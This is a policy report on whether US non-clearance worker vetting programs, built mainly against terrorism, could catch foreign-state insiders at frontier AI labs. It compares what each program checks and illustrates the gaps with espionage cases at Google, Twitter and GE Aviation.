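# Worker screening built for terrorism and the threat of state espionage at AI labs

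## What is vetting without a security clearance, and why is it proposed for AI labs?

Personnel vetting means checking a person's background before an employer or government gives them access to something worth protecting. The best-known American form leads to a security clearance, which makes a person eligible to see classified government information. Millions of other workers go through lighter screening for private jobs, such as unloading ships, hauling fuel, servicing aircraft or running nuclear reactors. Most of them never see classified information. Much of this lighter screening took its current form after the attacks of September 2001, when officials worried most about terrorists taking jobs that would let them kill people.

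Frontier AI companies worry instead that a foreign government might recruit or plant an employee to obtain their technology. Several proposals would bring government-backed screening into these companies, and the existing programs are the obvious ones to copy.

### Clearances and lighter checks

A security clearance is a federal agency's formal decision, after a background investigation, that a person is eligible to see classified information, which the government restricts because its release would damage national security. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023), the holder must also have a "need to know" what is in a particular document to read it. The three levels of clearance are confidential, secret and top secret. About 4.2 million people held a clearance in October 2019. The agency that sponsors the person usually makes the decision, and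 its adjudicators weigh the investigators' findings against thirteen guidelines, which cover matters such as criminal conduct and foreign influence.

Non-clearance vetting is screening that the government requires or runs for private workers who get no access to classified information. Passing gives a worker a narrower permission, such as walking through a dock without an escort, driving dangerous cargo or taking a job in a bank. This vetting is separate from the background investigation for federal workers, which a shorter Congressional Research Service brief explains nearly everyone who works for the federal government undergoes, with or without a clearance.

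Vetting without a clearance is also separate from the checks that companies buy. The National Employment Law Project, an advocacy group, told Congress in 2007 that 80 percent of large American employers looked at criminal histories, up from 50 percent in 1996. But commercial screeners search by name, in databases with gaps. The National Infrastructure Advisory Council, which advises the president, found in its *Final Report and Recommendations on the Insider Threat to Critical Infrastructures* (2008) that most employers had no legal route to the FBI's fingerprint records. Companies also cannot search the terrorist watchlist, the government's list of known or suspected terrorists. According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, searching that list is an inherently governmental function. Much of what the government contributes to non-clearance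 vetting is therefore access to records, or a search of them on a company's behalf.

The main programs differ in who vets workers and who makes the final decision. At seaports, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) decides who gets a credential for unescorted access to secure areas. TSA also vets truck drivers before a state licenses them to carry hazardous materials. At airports, TSA vets workers such as mechanics and baggage handlers before the airport operator issues them badges for restricted areas. At nuclear plants, the operator decides who gets unescorted access, under Nuclear Regulatory Commission rules. Federally insured banks may check recruits' fingerprints against FBI records, and they make their own hiring decisions within legal limits.

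High-risk chemical plants had their own program from 2007 until July 2023, when Congress let its authority lapse. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, required the plants to vet staff and certain unescorted visitors against the watchlist.

Banks and nuclear plants screened staff before 2001 to guard against fraud and sabotage. The port credential comes from a 2002 maritime security law, and the check on drivers comes from the USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed about six weeks after the September 11 attacks. Congress also widened the checks on airport workers that autumn. The chemical program came later, but HS Today's *CFATS Expiration*, written from inside CISA, describes it as a direct response to the attacks, meant to prevent another on that scale.

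### What an AI lab holds

In this report, an AI lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that builds the most capable AI models. Its most portable asset is its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Training a model is expensive, but anyone who copies the weights can run the model without training it again.

Training methods are harder to secure because they are in code, documents and engineers' heads. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo's proposal for protecting American AI from the most capable states, lists "algorithmic insights" alongside model weights as sensitive assets. Former OpenAI employees have complained that anybody who could access the company's code could see the technical details of many projects, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*.

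Some models are valuable because few people have them. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic was giving its Mythos model, which can rapidly find vulnerabilities across computer networks, only to organizations it trusted. A state without access would have military and commercial reasons to want a copy. Executives' plans and private conversations are also valuable, since they can reveal which governments a company is courting and what it will build next. In October 2026 federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer on a charge of hiding a recorder in an executive conference room.

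The person best placed to take any of this is an insider, meaning someone with authorized access to an organization's systems, premises or information who may misuse it. Official definitions differ. The National Infrastructure Advisory Council's definition requires an intent to cause harm, and covers contractors, vendors and former employees who remember where the weak points are. *Insider Threat Mitigation for U.S. Critical Infrastructure Entities* (2024), a guide for private firms from the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, which coordinates the government's counterintelligence work, includes people who do harm through carelessness.

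The breadth of the term matters for a lab because screening only the researchers would leave out other people who walk through the same rooms. OpenAI tells employees in training sessions to wipe down whiteboards in case a foreign power has compromised the kitchen or cleaning staff, according to a Wall Street Journal story carried by Mint.

A spy in a lab also behaves differently from the terrorists that port and chemical plant screening was designed to stop. A terrorist who gets a job at a chemical plant intends to use the access once, in an attack that everyone will notice. An employee who copies a file for a foreign state leaves the original in place and has every reason to keep coming to work.

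### Why clearances do not reach most lab staff

A person can get a security clearance only if a federal agency sponsors them, and an agency may do so only when the job requires access to classified material. An engineer who trains a commercial model does no classified work, however valuable the model, so no agency can sponsor them. Labs with classified government contracts can get clearances for the staff who work on those contracts, but most people with access to the model weights work on other things.

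The citizenship requirement would exclude many others, because clearances generally go only to US citizens, with narrow exceptions for people with special expertise whose previous ten years investigators can examine. The leading labs employ large numbers of foreign nationals, and China supplies much of the world's top AI talent, according to Mint. The wait is also an obstacle for companies that have hired thousands of people quickly. The Congressional Research Service found that in fiscal year 2019, even the fastest 90 percent of cases took an average of 125 days for a secret clearance and 172 for top secret.

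Labs can screen people without the government, and some have. In June 2024 PYMNTS's *Tech Firms Tighten Staff Scrutiny Over China Spying Concerns* relayed a Financial Times report that Google and OpenAI had begun closer checks on employees and recruits. Advocates of a government role doubt that private effort will be enough. Nevo argues that a company has too little incentive to prevent a foreign state from stealing or tampering with its models, because it suffers only a fraction of the damage. Nevo adds that a company that spends heavily on security while its rivals do not will fall behind them.

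Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, similarly wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". OpenAI disputes this. Its spokesperson told reporters that the company invests heavily in protection against insiders and nation-states, and that its recent actions showed the program was working.

The proposals so far give few details about who should screen whom, and for what. Nevo proposes that CISA and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which conducts most clearance investigations, develop a screening process for AI staff with access to sensitive systems. He cites nuclear regulation as a legal precedent and concedes that employment law might need exceptions. In NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*, Jacob Coxon, who worked at both companies, calls for mandatory background checks and perhaps hiring limits like those in the aerospace and defense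 industries. He says he is "90% sure" that Chinese spies are already inside the labs, but the article gives no evidence for this. The government has not made vetting mandatory, but under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), agencies may help willing companies vet personnel.

### The mismatch argument

The objection to borrowing from ports and chemical plants has three steps.

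1. The people who run the existing programs look for past crimes and ties to terrorism.
2. A foreign intelligence service, meaning a state agency that gathers secrets abroad, prefers people who have neither.
3. A lab that copied the programs would therefore miss its main threat.

The objection depends on the idea of a clean record, meaning no disqualifying conviction, no watchlist entry, and no identity or immigration problem that a record check would find. An intelligence service that wants to place its own candidate can pick one with a clean record. If it prefers to recruit someone already inside, finding a person with a clean record is even easier, because everyone on the payroll has passed the employer's screening.

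Nevo lists bribery, extortion and the placement of candidates among the ways an adversary could use people to target a lab. Of these, only placement involves someone who is already hostile when screened for hiring. In one scenario from OpenAI's staff training, a spy with a child at a San Francisco playground makes small talk with an employee and asks about work. Even a thorough check of the employee's past would not detect an approach made after hiring.

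The National Counterintelligence and Security Center holds that in the vast majority of documented insider cases, the person became a threat over time rather than starting as one. The National Infrastructure Advisory Council judged in 2008 that initial background checks "will do little" to identify existing employees whose behavior changes. It added that rigorous investigation could significantly reduce infiltration from outside, but success would probably push attackers toward recruiting or compromising trusted staff. These are expert judgments drawn from known cases, which exclude anyone who joined as a spy and was never caught. That gap may make it look more common than it is for insiders to become threats after they are hired.

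The Council's members set out to study threats to essential services such as power and water, but their report described state economic espionage as their most significant and perhaps least anticipated finding. Yet their main proposal on screening was to give companies access to FBI criminal records. They acknowledged that no research available at the time directly linked past convictions to the risk an employee poses. They also wanted more research on the psychology of insiders in economic espionage cases, where existing models were weakest.

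The size of the mismatch depends on which program a lab copies. Some programs, especially those at nuclear plants, do more than search records. The word "main" in the argument's conclusion is also justified only if states are a larger danger to labs than thieves, saboteurs or angry employees.

### The case for starting with basic checks

People who favor basic screening can accept most of this and still want it. Their first argument is cost. In 2023 the Defense Department charged other agencies between $420 and $5,410 for a standard clearance investigation, depending on its depth. A watchlist check only compares identifying details with a list. CISA was checking about 9,000 names a month for chemical plants when its authority lapsed.

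Such checks also stop some people. Over the life of its vetting program, CISA counted more than ten people with possible ties to terrorism. That is a small number from so many names, and the ties may not have been real, but a single attacker at a site storing toxic gas could do enormous harm. Nobody can count the people who stayed away because they expected a check. GAO's *Chemical Security* (2026) recommended that CISA identify, evaluate and implement options for voluntary vetting, so the government's auditors still think the check is worth having.

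A better-documented advantage of fingerprints is that they expose false names. According to Justice Department figures cited by the National Infrastructure Advisory Council, about 600,000 of the fingerprint checks that the FBI ran for jobs and licenses in 1997 turned up a criminal record. In 11.7 percent of those cases, or roughly 70,000, the person had given a name different from the one on the record, and a search by name would have missed it. But a foreign agent who has never been arrested in the United States has no prints on file to match, so fingerprinting would mostly help a lab catch ordinary criminals and impostors.

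A basic check may help even against a state. If it blocks the crudest attempts to place an agent, the state's intelligence service has to find an agent with a credible history or recruit an existing employee, and both take longer and involve more people who might talk. The Council regarded this shift in tactics as a problem to plan for, but still called screening a critical component of any program against insiders.

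It also said an employer should establish the right level of trust at hiring, monitor whether that trust remains justified, and withdraw access when someone violates it. Screening could therefore serve as a base, since monitoring is of little use if the company does not know whom it is monitoring.

Critics worry that companies will stop at the first of those tasks. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center warns of a "check the box syndrome", in which organizations assume that a security program in name only is better than none and end up with serious gaps. For example, a lab could fingerprint every recruit and announce that it had adopted the standard used at U.S. ports, but still give all of them access to its whole code base.

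## What do the existing programs check, and what can each check see?

A lab that copied the standard for U.S. port workers would be copying rules that TSA also applies to truck drivers who carry hazardous materials. The rules are in *Credentialing and Security Threat Assessments*, a part of the Code of Federal Regulations that was still in force in August 2026.

According to the Code of Federal Regulations, TSA refuses an applicant on any of four grounds: a disqualifying crime, an ineligible immigration status, a security threat that TSA finds through its own analysis, or a history of mental incapacity or commitment to a mental health facility.

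### Ports and hazardous cargo

Some felonies disqualify an applicant for life. The list in the Code of Federal Regulations begins with espionage, sedition, treason and federal terrorism crimes. It also includes murder, explosives offenses, bomb threats, improper transport of hazardous material and any crime involving a serious transportation security incident.

The list includes espionage, but the offense counts only if a court has convicted the applicant of it or found them not guilty by reason of insanity. TSA's public version of the list, *Disqualifying Offenses Factors*, adds guilty and no-contest pleas. An uncaught spy would have none of these on record, and a lab would rarely need TSA's help to learn that a court had convicted a recruit of spying.

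A longer list of felonies disqualifies people for a limited time. It covers weapons offenses, extortion, fraud, bribery, smuggling, immigration violations, drug dealing, arson, kidnapping, rape, assault with intent to kill, robbery and fraudulent entry into a seaport. Applicants are ineligible if they were convicted within seven years before applying, or left prison for the crime within five years before applying. Someone with a nine-year-old bribery conviction could get a port credential if the sentence was probation, but not if they left prison four years ago.

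Neither list includes theft of trade secrets or unauthorized access to computers, charges a prosecutor might bring against someone who took a lab's files. A broad reading of "dishonesty, fraud, or misrepresentation" might cover some of these cases. TSA can also refuse a person with a conviction for a serious crime outside the lists, with extensive convictions in any country, or with more than 365 consecutive days in prison.

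TSA sometimes acts before a verdict. An outstanding warrant or indictment for a listed felony disqualifies the applicant until a court or prosecutor resolves it. If a fingerprint check finds an arrest for a listed crime with no recorded outcome, the applicant has 60 days to prove that the arrest did not end in a conviction. Both rules apply only if the police have already taken an interest in the applicant.

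The immigration rule is looser than the citizenship requirement for a security clearance. Permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum are eligible, and so are workers on H-1B, L-1 and O-1 visas, which American technology companies commonly use to hire foreign engineers. With a few exceptions, such as commercial drivers from Canada and Mexico, eligibility depends on a person's legal status, not their country of origin. When one of these visas expires, the employer must take back the credential. A foreign agent who had a valid work visa or had become a citizen would meet the rule.

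The mental-capacity rule covers people whom a court or other authority has found to be dangerous or unable to manage their own affairs because of mental illness or a similar condition. It also covers people an authority has formally committed to a mental health facility, but not those admitted voluntarily or for observation.

TSA's own analysis is the part of the process that could in principle find a spy. Officials may search Interpol and other international databases, terrorist watchlists, and "any other databases relevant to determining whether an applicant poses" a security threat. The terrorist watchlist is the best known of these. Before 2003, several agencies kept separate lists and did not always share or compare them. That year, a presidential directive issued in response to the September 11 attacks created a center under the FBI to merge the lists, according to the Congressional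 Research Service's *The Terrorist Screening Database* (2016).

The merged list is an unclassified dataset containing names, birth dates, photographs and fingerprints, which officials draw from a larger classified dataset. GAO describes the people on it as those the government has identified as having a "nexus to terrorism". That description does not cover a rival state's intelligence officer or an engineer whom the officer pays.

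### Airports

The Federal Aviation Administration introduced the current fingerprint check for airport badges in *Criminal History Records Checks* (2001), a rule that took effect on December 6, 2001, less than three months after September 11. The agency had concluded that its existing method, investigating applicants' employment, was not adequate. Airport operators now send fingerprints through TSA for an FBI records check before they let anyone work unescorted in restricted areas.

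The disqualifying crimes come from an act of Congress, and the U.S. Code sets a ten-year look-back for all of them. Many concern aviation, such as hijacking, interfering with a flight crew or carrying a weapon aboard an aircraft. The list in the Code of Federal Regulations also includes espionage, sedition, treason, and felonies involving theft, burglary, bribery or dishonesty.

The airport list is wider than the port list in some respects and weaker in others. For example, a felony conviction for stealing trade secrets would probably count as theft at an airport. But an espionage conviction from eleven years ago, which bars a person from port work for life, would not make them fail the airport fingerprint check. An arrest with no recorded outcome would not either, provided the operator had looked into it.

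The application form does not fill the gaps in the records, because the operator cannot use it to ask about money from abroad or contact with a foreign government. The form may contain only the list of crimes, a statement that the applicant has committed none of them, a notice about reporting later convictions, a declaration of truthfulness, and spaces for a name, signature and date. TSA vets badge applicants separately, and the fingerprint rule does not limit that vetting.

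### Chemical plants

While it ran, the chemical program required high-risk plants to make four checks, which CISA listed as identity, criminal history, legal authorization to work, and ties to terrorism. Only the terrorism check needed federal help.

The Department of Homeland Security told GAO in August 2026 that the program had vetted about 500,000 people and found 13 on the watchlist, or about one in 38,000. CISA spent roughly $500,000 a year on the vetting. GAO does not report what happened to the 13.

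Plants could comply in several ways, some stronger than others. They could send names and birth dates to CISA, rely on another federal vetting program, read a port credential electronically, or look at a badge issued by a federal program. CISA noted that a guard who only looks at a badge may not realize that it is fake, expired, or revoked.

The program has not returned since 2023. In its letter to GAO, the department rejected voluntary vetting for chemical plants, citing legal, privacy and resource problems. CBRNE Central's *Chemical Plant Security Program Remains Lapsed Three Years After Single Senate Objection* attributes the lapse largely to one senator's objection to renewal. The lapse was in the news again in November 2026, after police found a bomb at an ethanol plant in Peoria, Illinois, and about 5,000 people had to evacuate their homes and workplaces.

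According to Chemical Processing's *BioUrja Employee Indicted After Bomb Found at Illinois Plant* (2026), a grand jury indicted a man whom news outlets identified as a plant employee. The charges concern an emailed threat and have not gone to trial. Some outlets reported that he had a felony burglary conviction in Nebraska. If so, an ordinary criminal-history check could have found it without any federal program. Nothing in the reporting suggests a watchlist search would have returned anything.

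An employer that finds a criminal record still has to decide what to do about it. Burglary is on the airport list but not on the port list. Stephen Wallace, a former federal chemical-safety investigator, told the magazine that the company should have known about any past arrests and questioned the man about them. He added that the company might still have hired the man, perhaps with an escort.

### Banks

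Bank checks are the narrowest. Section 19 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act forbids an insured bank to employ a person convicted of a crime involving dishonesty, breach of trust or money laundering unless the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation consents. The ban also applies to people charged with such a crime who entered a pretrial diversion program, which usually lets a defendant avoid a conviction. Congress relaxed the law in 2022, mainly for older offenses.

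Fingerprint checks help banks find people with past convictions. The law targets embezzlers and fraudsters, for whom a past conviction is at least relevant evidence. It doesn't help a bank identify a teller or programmer whose first crime will be copying customer data for a foreign government.

### Nuclear plants

Nuclear operators have a broader task. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants* requires them to have "high assurance" that people with unescorted access are "trustworthy and reliable" and do not pose an unreasonable risk to public health and safety or to "the common defense and security". The rules also apply to anyone who could harm the plant's safety or security electronically, even from off site. Covering electronic access in this way would be a sensible starting point for a company whose main assets are on servers.

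The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the original version of the rule in May 1991. The operator must investigate several parts of the person's life:

- Identity. The operator validates the Social Security number and, for a foreign national, the claimed immigration status.
- Employment and education. The operator covers the previous three years, contacts every employer from the most recent year, and finds out what the person did while unemployed. If the person was studying, the operator confirms that they enrolled and received grades.
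- Credit. The operator reviews the person's full credit history. For someone who has lived abroad and lacks seven years of American credit history, it must document its attempts to get information from the other country.
- References. The operator interviews people about the applicant's character, but not close relatives or members of the same household.
- Criminal history. The operator weighs the whole record, with no fixed list of crimes.
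- Psychology. A licensed psychologist or psychiatrist interprets a standardized test, and interviews people with worrying scores or critical jobs.

The NRC's summary, *Access Authorization*, also lists drug and alcohol screening. Operators repeat some of the checks after hiring, and co-workers must report worrying behavior.

Some of these inquiries could expose an agent with an invented past, because a former employer may have no record of the person or a university may have no grades for them. When an employer or school does not reply within three business days, the operator must record that and find another source to confirm the claim. Lying on the application is enough on its own to deny access.

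Plant operators also share information, and a plant is not allowed to admit someone another plant has turned away unless that person repeats the full process. AI labs have no such system, so one lab may not know why another let a recruit go.

A real biography is much harder to fault, and an intelligence service that recruits a graduate student does not need to forge the degree. Three years is also a small part of the history of a researcher who may have moved between countries. If a state controls the foreign university or company that the operator contacts, its officials could vouch for a false history.

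The credit check may reveal heavy debts that recruiters could exploit through bribery, but most people in debt never betray their employers. It is weaker at detecting secret payments, since a bribe in cash or in a foreign account need not appear in an American credit file. A psychologist may notice signs of disturbance, but a calm, reliable engineer can work for a foreign state out of conviction or because officials have threatened a relative.

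### What must already have happened

Each check depends on an earlier event that left a record or a memory. The table lists that event for each check and shows whether recruitment by a foreign state would produce it. The last column assumes the person has a clean record.

| Check | Database or person asked | Event that must already have happened | Does foreign recruitment create it? |
|---|---|---|---|
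| Criminal conviction (all programs) | Criminal records, usually the FBI's | A court convicted the person of a relevant crime | No, unless the person is caught and convicted |
| Warrant or indictment (ports, hazardous cargo) | Criminal-justice records | Police or prosecutors took action over a listed felony | No, until investigators discover the spying |
| Watchlist (ports, hazardous cargo, airports, chemical plants until 2023) | FBI-managed terrorist watchlist | Officials linked the person to terrorism | No |
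| Other database searches (ports, hazardous cargo) | Interpol and any other relevant database | An agency recorded the person as a threat | Only if an agency already knows and its records are in a database that TSA searches |
| Immigration or work status (ports, hazardous cargo, chemical plants, nuclear) | Federal immigration records and documents | The person lost, lacked or lied about legal status | No |
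| Mental capacity (ports, hazardous cargo) | The rule names no database | A court or other authority made a finding or a commitment | No |
| Identity (all programs) | Identity documents, Social Security number, fingerprints | The person used a false name or number | Only if the state places someone under a false identity |
| Employment and education (nuclear) | Former employers and schools | The person lied, or left a job in a way that raises concern | Only if the state invents a history for the person |
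| Credit (nuclear) | National credit-reporting agency | The person built up debts or misused a financial identity | Not directly, though debt may make recruitment easier |
| References (nuclear) | Acquaintances outside the family and household | An acquaintance noticed something and is willing to report it | Rarely, because both sides try to hide it |
| Psychological assessment (nuclear) | Psychologist or psychiatrist | The person developed a condition that the test or interview can detect | No |
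| Drug and alcohol screening (nuclear) | Testing laboratory | The person recently used drugs or alcohol | No |

Most of the checks would not expose a state's agent. Identity, employment and education checks might expose one whose cover story is false, and a search of other databases might expose one the government has already found. Neither would expose an agent who is a real engineer and whose name is not yet in a counterintelligence file.

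### Does the gap lie in the law or in the data?

This gap may exist because officials lack the legal power to turn away someone they suspect of spying, or because they have the power but search records that contain nothing about spies. A lab or a legislature would need a different remedy in each case.

The wording of the rules for port and hazardous-cargo workers suggests that what the checks can detect depends mostly on the data. TSA can find that someone is a security threat without a conviction. It may act on a search of any relevant database, even if the search shows only that the person "is suspected of posing" such a threat. An older version of this rule, *Other analyses* in the Code of Federal Regulations, defined the threat more explicitly, disqualifying anyone TSA suspected of terrorism or of threatening national or transportation security.

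That three-part list no longer appears in the section on database searches, but it remains in a nearby section of the Code of Federal Regulations. TSA may revoke a credential at once if it determines that an applicant poses an immediate threat to "transportation security, national security, or of terrorism". The Code's rule for air cargo workers goes further, because a suspected threat to national security is enough for TSA to treat an applicant as a security threat.

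The drafters listed national security separately from terrorism, so it must cover something more, and spying for another country is an obvious candidate. TSA's lawyers might object that the agency exists to protect transportation, and that a worker who copies commercial secrets does not endanger a port. The regulations do not limit TSA to screening for terrorists, but they also do not settle how far beyond terrorism it could go.

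The data a program searches matter more than its list of disqualifying conduct. If Congress added suspected espionage to every list, TSA would still search the same databases and find nothing on a recruited engineer with a clean record.

Suppose Congress changed no law, but the FBI opened a file on the engineer and put the name in a database that TSA already searches. TSA could then use its existing powers to refuse the engineer a port credential. But the FBI might not want to share the name, because a refusal would warn the suspect. Even if the FBI shared every name, the search would find only people investigators had already noticed.

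The law is narrower in the other programs. At an airport, the operator's fingerprint check can disqualify a worker only for a conviction on a fixed list, not on suspicion. The federal part of the chemical program searched only for ties to terrorism. Lawmakers could broaden both checks, but they would still need a source of information about foreign recruitment.

Nuclear operators, by contrast, have a legal standard broad enough to cover a spy, and they may add to the required inquiries. But none of the required inquiries is about contact with foreign officials, foreign income or travel. The only one about a person's life abroad is the attempt to get foreign credit information, which is meant to show whether the person is financially responsible.

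None of these rules applies to AI labs. TSA's powers over port workers do not extend to software engineers, and CISA officials told GAO that they had no explicit authority to restore the old program even for chemical plants. A lab would therefore probably need new legislation, or a new use of existing powers, before federal officials could check its workers against the watchlist. Either would allow the checks but would not change what the watchlist contains.

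### The British comparison

Britain names its checks more plainly. Its Counter-Terrorist Check is for people who will work close to public figures, handle information that would help terrorists, or go unescorted into places at particular risk of attack. Vetting officials check the person's questionnaire against criminal records and the files of MI5, the domestic security service.

The main level above it is the Security Check, which people usually need for regular access to secret material. It adds a review of credit and financial history. Developed Vetting, which is for frequent, unsupervised access to top secret material, adds a long personal interview, a closer review of finances and interviews with people who know the candidate.

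The name of the Counter-Terrorist Check, the lowest of these checks, describes the jobs it protects better than the records it uses. MI5 works against foreign spies as well as terrorists, so its files could reveal a candidate's known link to a foreign agency. Vetting officials also consult MI5 at the higher levels, where they gather mostly new information by looking into the candidate's finances and talking to the candidate and others. British practice therefore also suggests that a check against espionage depends less on a broader legal definition than on gathering information that no database holds.

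## How do foreign states get insiders at technology companies, and would these checks have flagged them?

A foreign intelligence service usually needs months to recruit an insider. An officer has to find someone with useful access, get to know them, and learn what might persuade them before asking for anything. Court records from the past decade describe several such efforts in detail. They often cover the employee's earlier life too, so it is possible to estimate what each record check would have returned when the company hired them.

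### Routes into a company

Most recruitment starts with a search for people who have access. This is easy with engineers, because many list their employer, team and specialty on public networking sites. Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, said in October 2023 that Chinese agents had secretly approached more than 20,000 people in Britain online. The contact may pose as a recruiter, an academic or a trade official. Early requests are for information that isn't secret, so the employee gets used to answering and to accepting small favors. When a request for something confidential comes, the employee may be afraid to report it, because that would mean admitting to everything that came before.

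Paid consulting is a common cover for those early requests. Jun Wei Yeo, a Singaporean who pleaded guilty in Washington in 2020 to working illegally for Chinese intelligence, set up a fake consulting company and advertised jobs online. More than 400 people sent him résumés, and about nine in ten were American military or government personnel with security clearances. He paid some of his contacts to write reports, which he passed to his handlers. A job offer can also serve as cover. An engineer who hopes to become a chief technology officer has a strong reason to show a future employer what they know, and engineers receive so many offers that one more does not stand out.

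Some governments also run talent programs, which offer salaries, research money or start-up funding to experts who bring their skills to the country. Applicants submit proposals describing what they would contribute. Joining such a program is not a crime by itself, and many members are scientists who want to work in their home country. Proposals become a problem when they depend on an employer's property. Xiaorong You, a chemist who had worked for Coca-Cola, stole formulas for coatings that line drink cans and sought support from China's Thousand Talents program for a company that would make the coatings. A judge sentenced her to 14 years in prison in 2022.

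Officials can also pressure an employee through relatives. In a case American prosecutors brought in 2020, Chinese officials had a man's elderly father flown to New Jersey to press his son to return to China and face charges. They wanted the man rather than his employer's secrets, but officials could pressure an engineer the same way. This method doesn't depend on debt, a grievance or bad character in the employee, so it is the hardest for a background check to anticipate.

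Other employees volunteer, perhaps because they want money, resent their employer, feel loyal to another country or plan to start a business there. No intelligence officer has to spot or befriend them, so there may be no suspicious contact to notice until late.

Finally, a state can place an applicant, who may use a real name and career or a false or stolen identity. A false identity is the only feature of any of these routes that a record check is designed to detect on the day of hiring.

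### Linwei Ding at Google

Ding moved to the United States in 2010 for a master's degree, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. He worked for several Silicon Valley companies before Google hired him as a software engineer in 2019, and he became a permanent resident in 2021.

Between about May 2022 and April 2023, Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal Google Cloud account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages covered the chips and data-center systems Google uses to train and run large AI models, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. They did not include model weights, but a competitor could have used them to build the machines that produce weights. Prosecutors said in their first indictment that Ding pasted text from Google's files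 into a notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

The order of events suggests that nobody had to persuade Linwei Ding to copy Google's technology. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* dates his first upload to May 21, 2022. Around June he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of Rongshu, a young Chinese company, and prosecutors say the offer came several months after the copying began. In 2023 he founded his own Chinese company, Zhisuan, and told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Late that year he applied to a government talent program in Shanghai. In his application, which the Justice Department quoted, he said he would help China have computing infrastructure "on par with the international level".

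Ding did not tell Google about either company. While he was in China promoting Zhisuan, he had an intern scan his badge in California so he would seem to be at the office. According to the indictment, Google first questioned him in December 2023, after noticing that he had uploaded files while in China. He said he wanted a record of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted them. Later that month, Google learned that he had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. Its investigators then searched his network history and found the uploads from the year before.

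A San Francisco jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which means stealing them with the intent or knowledge that a foreign government will benefit. On August 20, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He ruled that no rational jury could have been sure that Ding knew or intended, when he copied the files, that the Chinese government would benefit.

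The trade-secret convictions stood. On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. The standard range was zero to six months, and Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement. Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*. He is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

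The existing programs would probably have passed Ding in 2019. He had a real degree, real former employers and the legal right to work, and reports of the case mention no earlier conviction. Even a weekly search of criminal records would have returned nothing until prosecutors indicted him in March 2024, two months after he left Google.

The lists would be of limited use even now. Ding's sentence is slightly too short for TSA to refuse him a port credential on that ground alone, though TSA could still treat the theft as a serious crime outside its lists. But an airport operator would probably have to turn him away.

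Chhabria's ruling also complicates any proposal to ask engineers about ties to foreign governments. If Google had asked Ding in mid-2022, he could perhaps have truthfully said he had none. He did conceal a business interest and, later, his travel.

### Two employees at Twitter

Saudi officials recruited employees at Twitter, now X, to learn who was anonymously criticizing the kingdom. Ahmad Abouammo, an American citizen, managed the company's media partnerships in the Middle East and North Africa from 2013 to 2015. Ali Alzabarah, a Saudi engineer, joined in 2013 to help keep the site running.

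Abouammo's job required him to be friendly with prominent Saudis, so his first meetings with a Saudi official would not have looked odd. Prosecutors said the official, who ran the private office of Prince Mohammed bin Salman, gave him a luxury watch in London in December 2014. Abouammo then looked up private details of an account that was embarrassing the royal family. He passed on information about two dissidents in return for the watch, worth $42,000, and two wire transfers of $100,000 each, according to The Straits Times' *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee's obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case*. The money went to a bank account in Lebanon that a relative had opened. He later listed the watch on Craigslist.

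Alzabarah had access to much more user data. According to the 2019 complaint against him, he flew to Washington in May 2015 to meet the same official, and within a week he began looking up users' data. By November he had viewed the details of more than 6,000 accounts, including some that the Saudi police had asked Twitter about. He was an engineer who maintained the site, and his job gave him no reason to look at them.

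Twitter's own screening did not uncover this. The New York Times reported in 2018 that Western intelligence officials had warned the company in late 2015 that the Saudis were grooming Alzabarah. When managers confronted him that December, he admitted looking at the data and said he had been curious. They put him on leave and had him escorted from the building. The next day he flew to Saudi Arabia with his wife and daughter, and he has never stood trial.

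In August 2022 a San Francisco jury convicted Abouammo of acting as an unregistered foreign agent, fraud, money laundering and falsifying a document. The document was a fake invoice meant to make the Saudi payments look like consulting fees. He created it at his home in Seattle while FBI agents were there to interview him. He was sentenced to three and a half years and left prison in June 2025. On June 11, 2026, the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the document conviction because prosecutors had tried him in the wrong state, but it left the foreign-agent and fraud convictions in place.

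Abouammo and Alzabarah would probably have passed every check. They joined Twitter before the official approached them, and the public court records describe no earlier crimes. Abouammo could have met the citizenship requirement for a security clearance. A nuclear operator's credit check would have missed the payments to him, because the money was abroad in someone else's name. The information that stopped Alzabarah came from an intelligence agency, and Twitter received it only because someone decided to share it.

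### The approach to an engineer at GE Aviation

The GE case shows most clearly how an intelligence officer works, because the FBI controlled the last part of it. Xu Yanjun was a deputy division director in the Jiangsu province branch of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. American prosecutors said that from at least December 2013 he looked for experts at leading aviation companies and had them invited to China, often to give a talk at a university. His side paid their travel costs and a fee.

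GE Aviation was the only company making certain jet-engine fan blades and casings from composite materials, which are lighter than metal. In March 2017 an academic contact invited one of its engineers in Cincinnati to speak at a university in Nanjing. The engineer went a few weeks later and gave a technical talk to an academic audience without clearing it with GE. Afterward he met Xu, who used a false name and said he worked for a provincial association that promoted science. The engineer came home with $3,500 in cash and his expenses paid.

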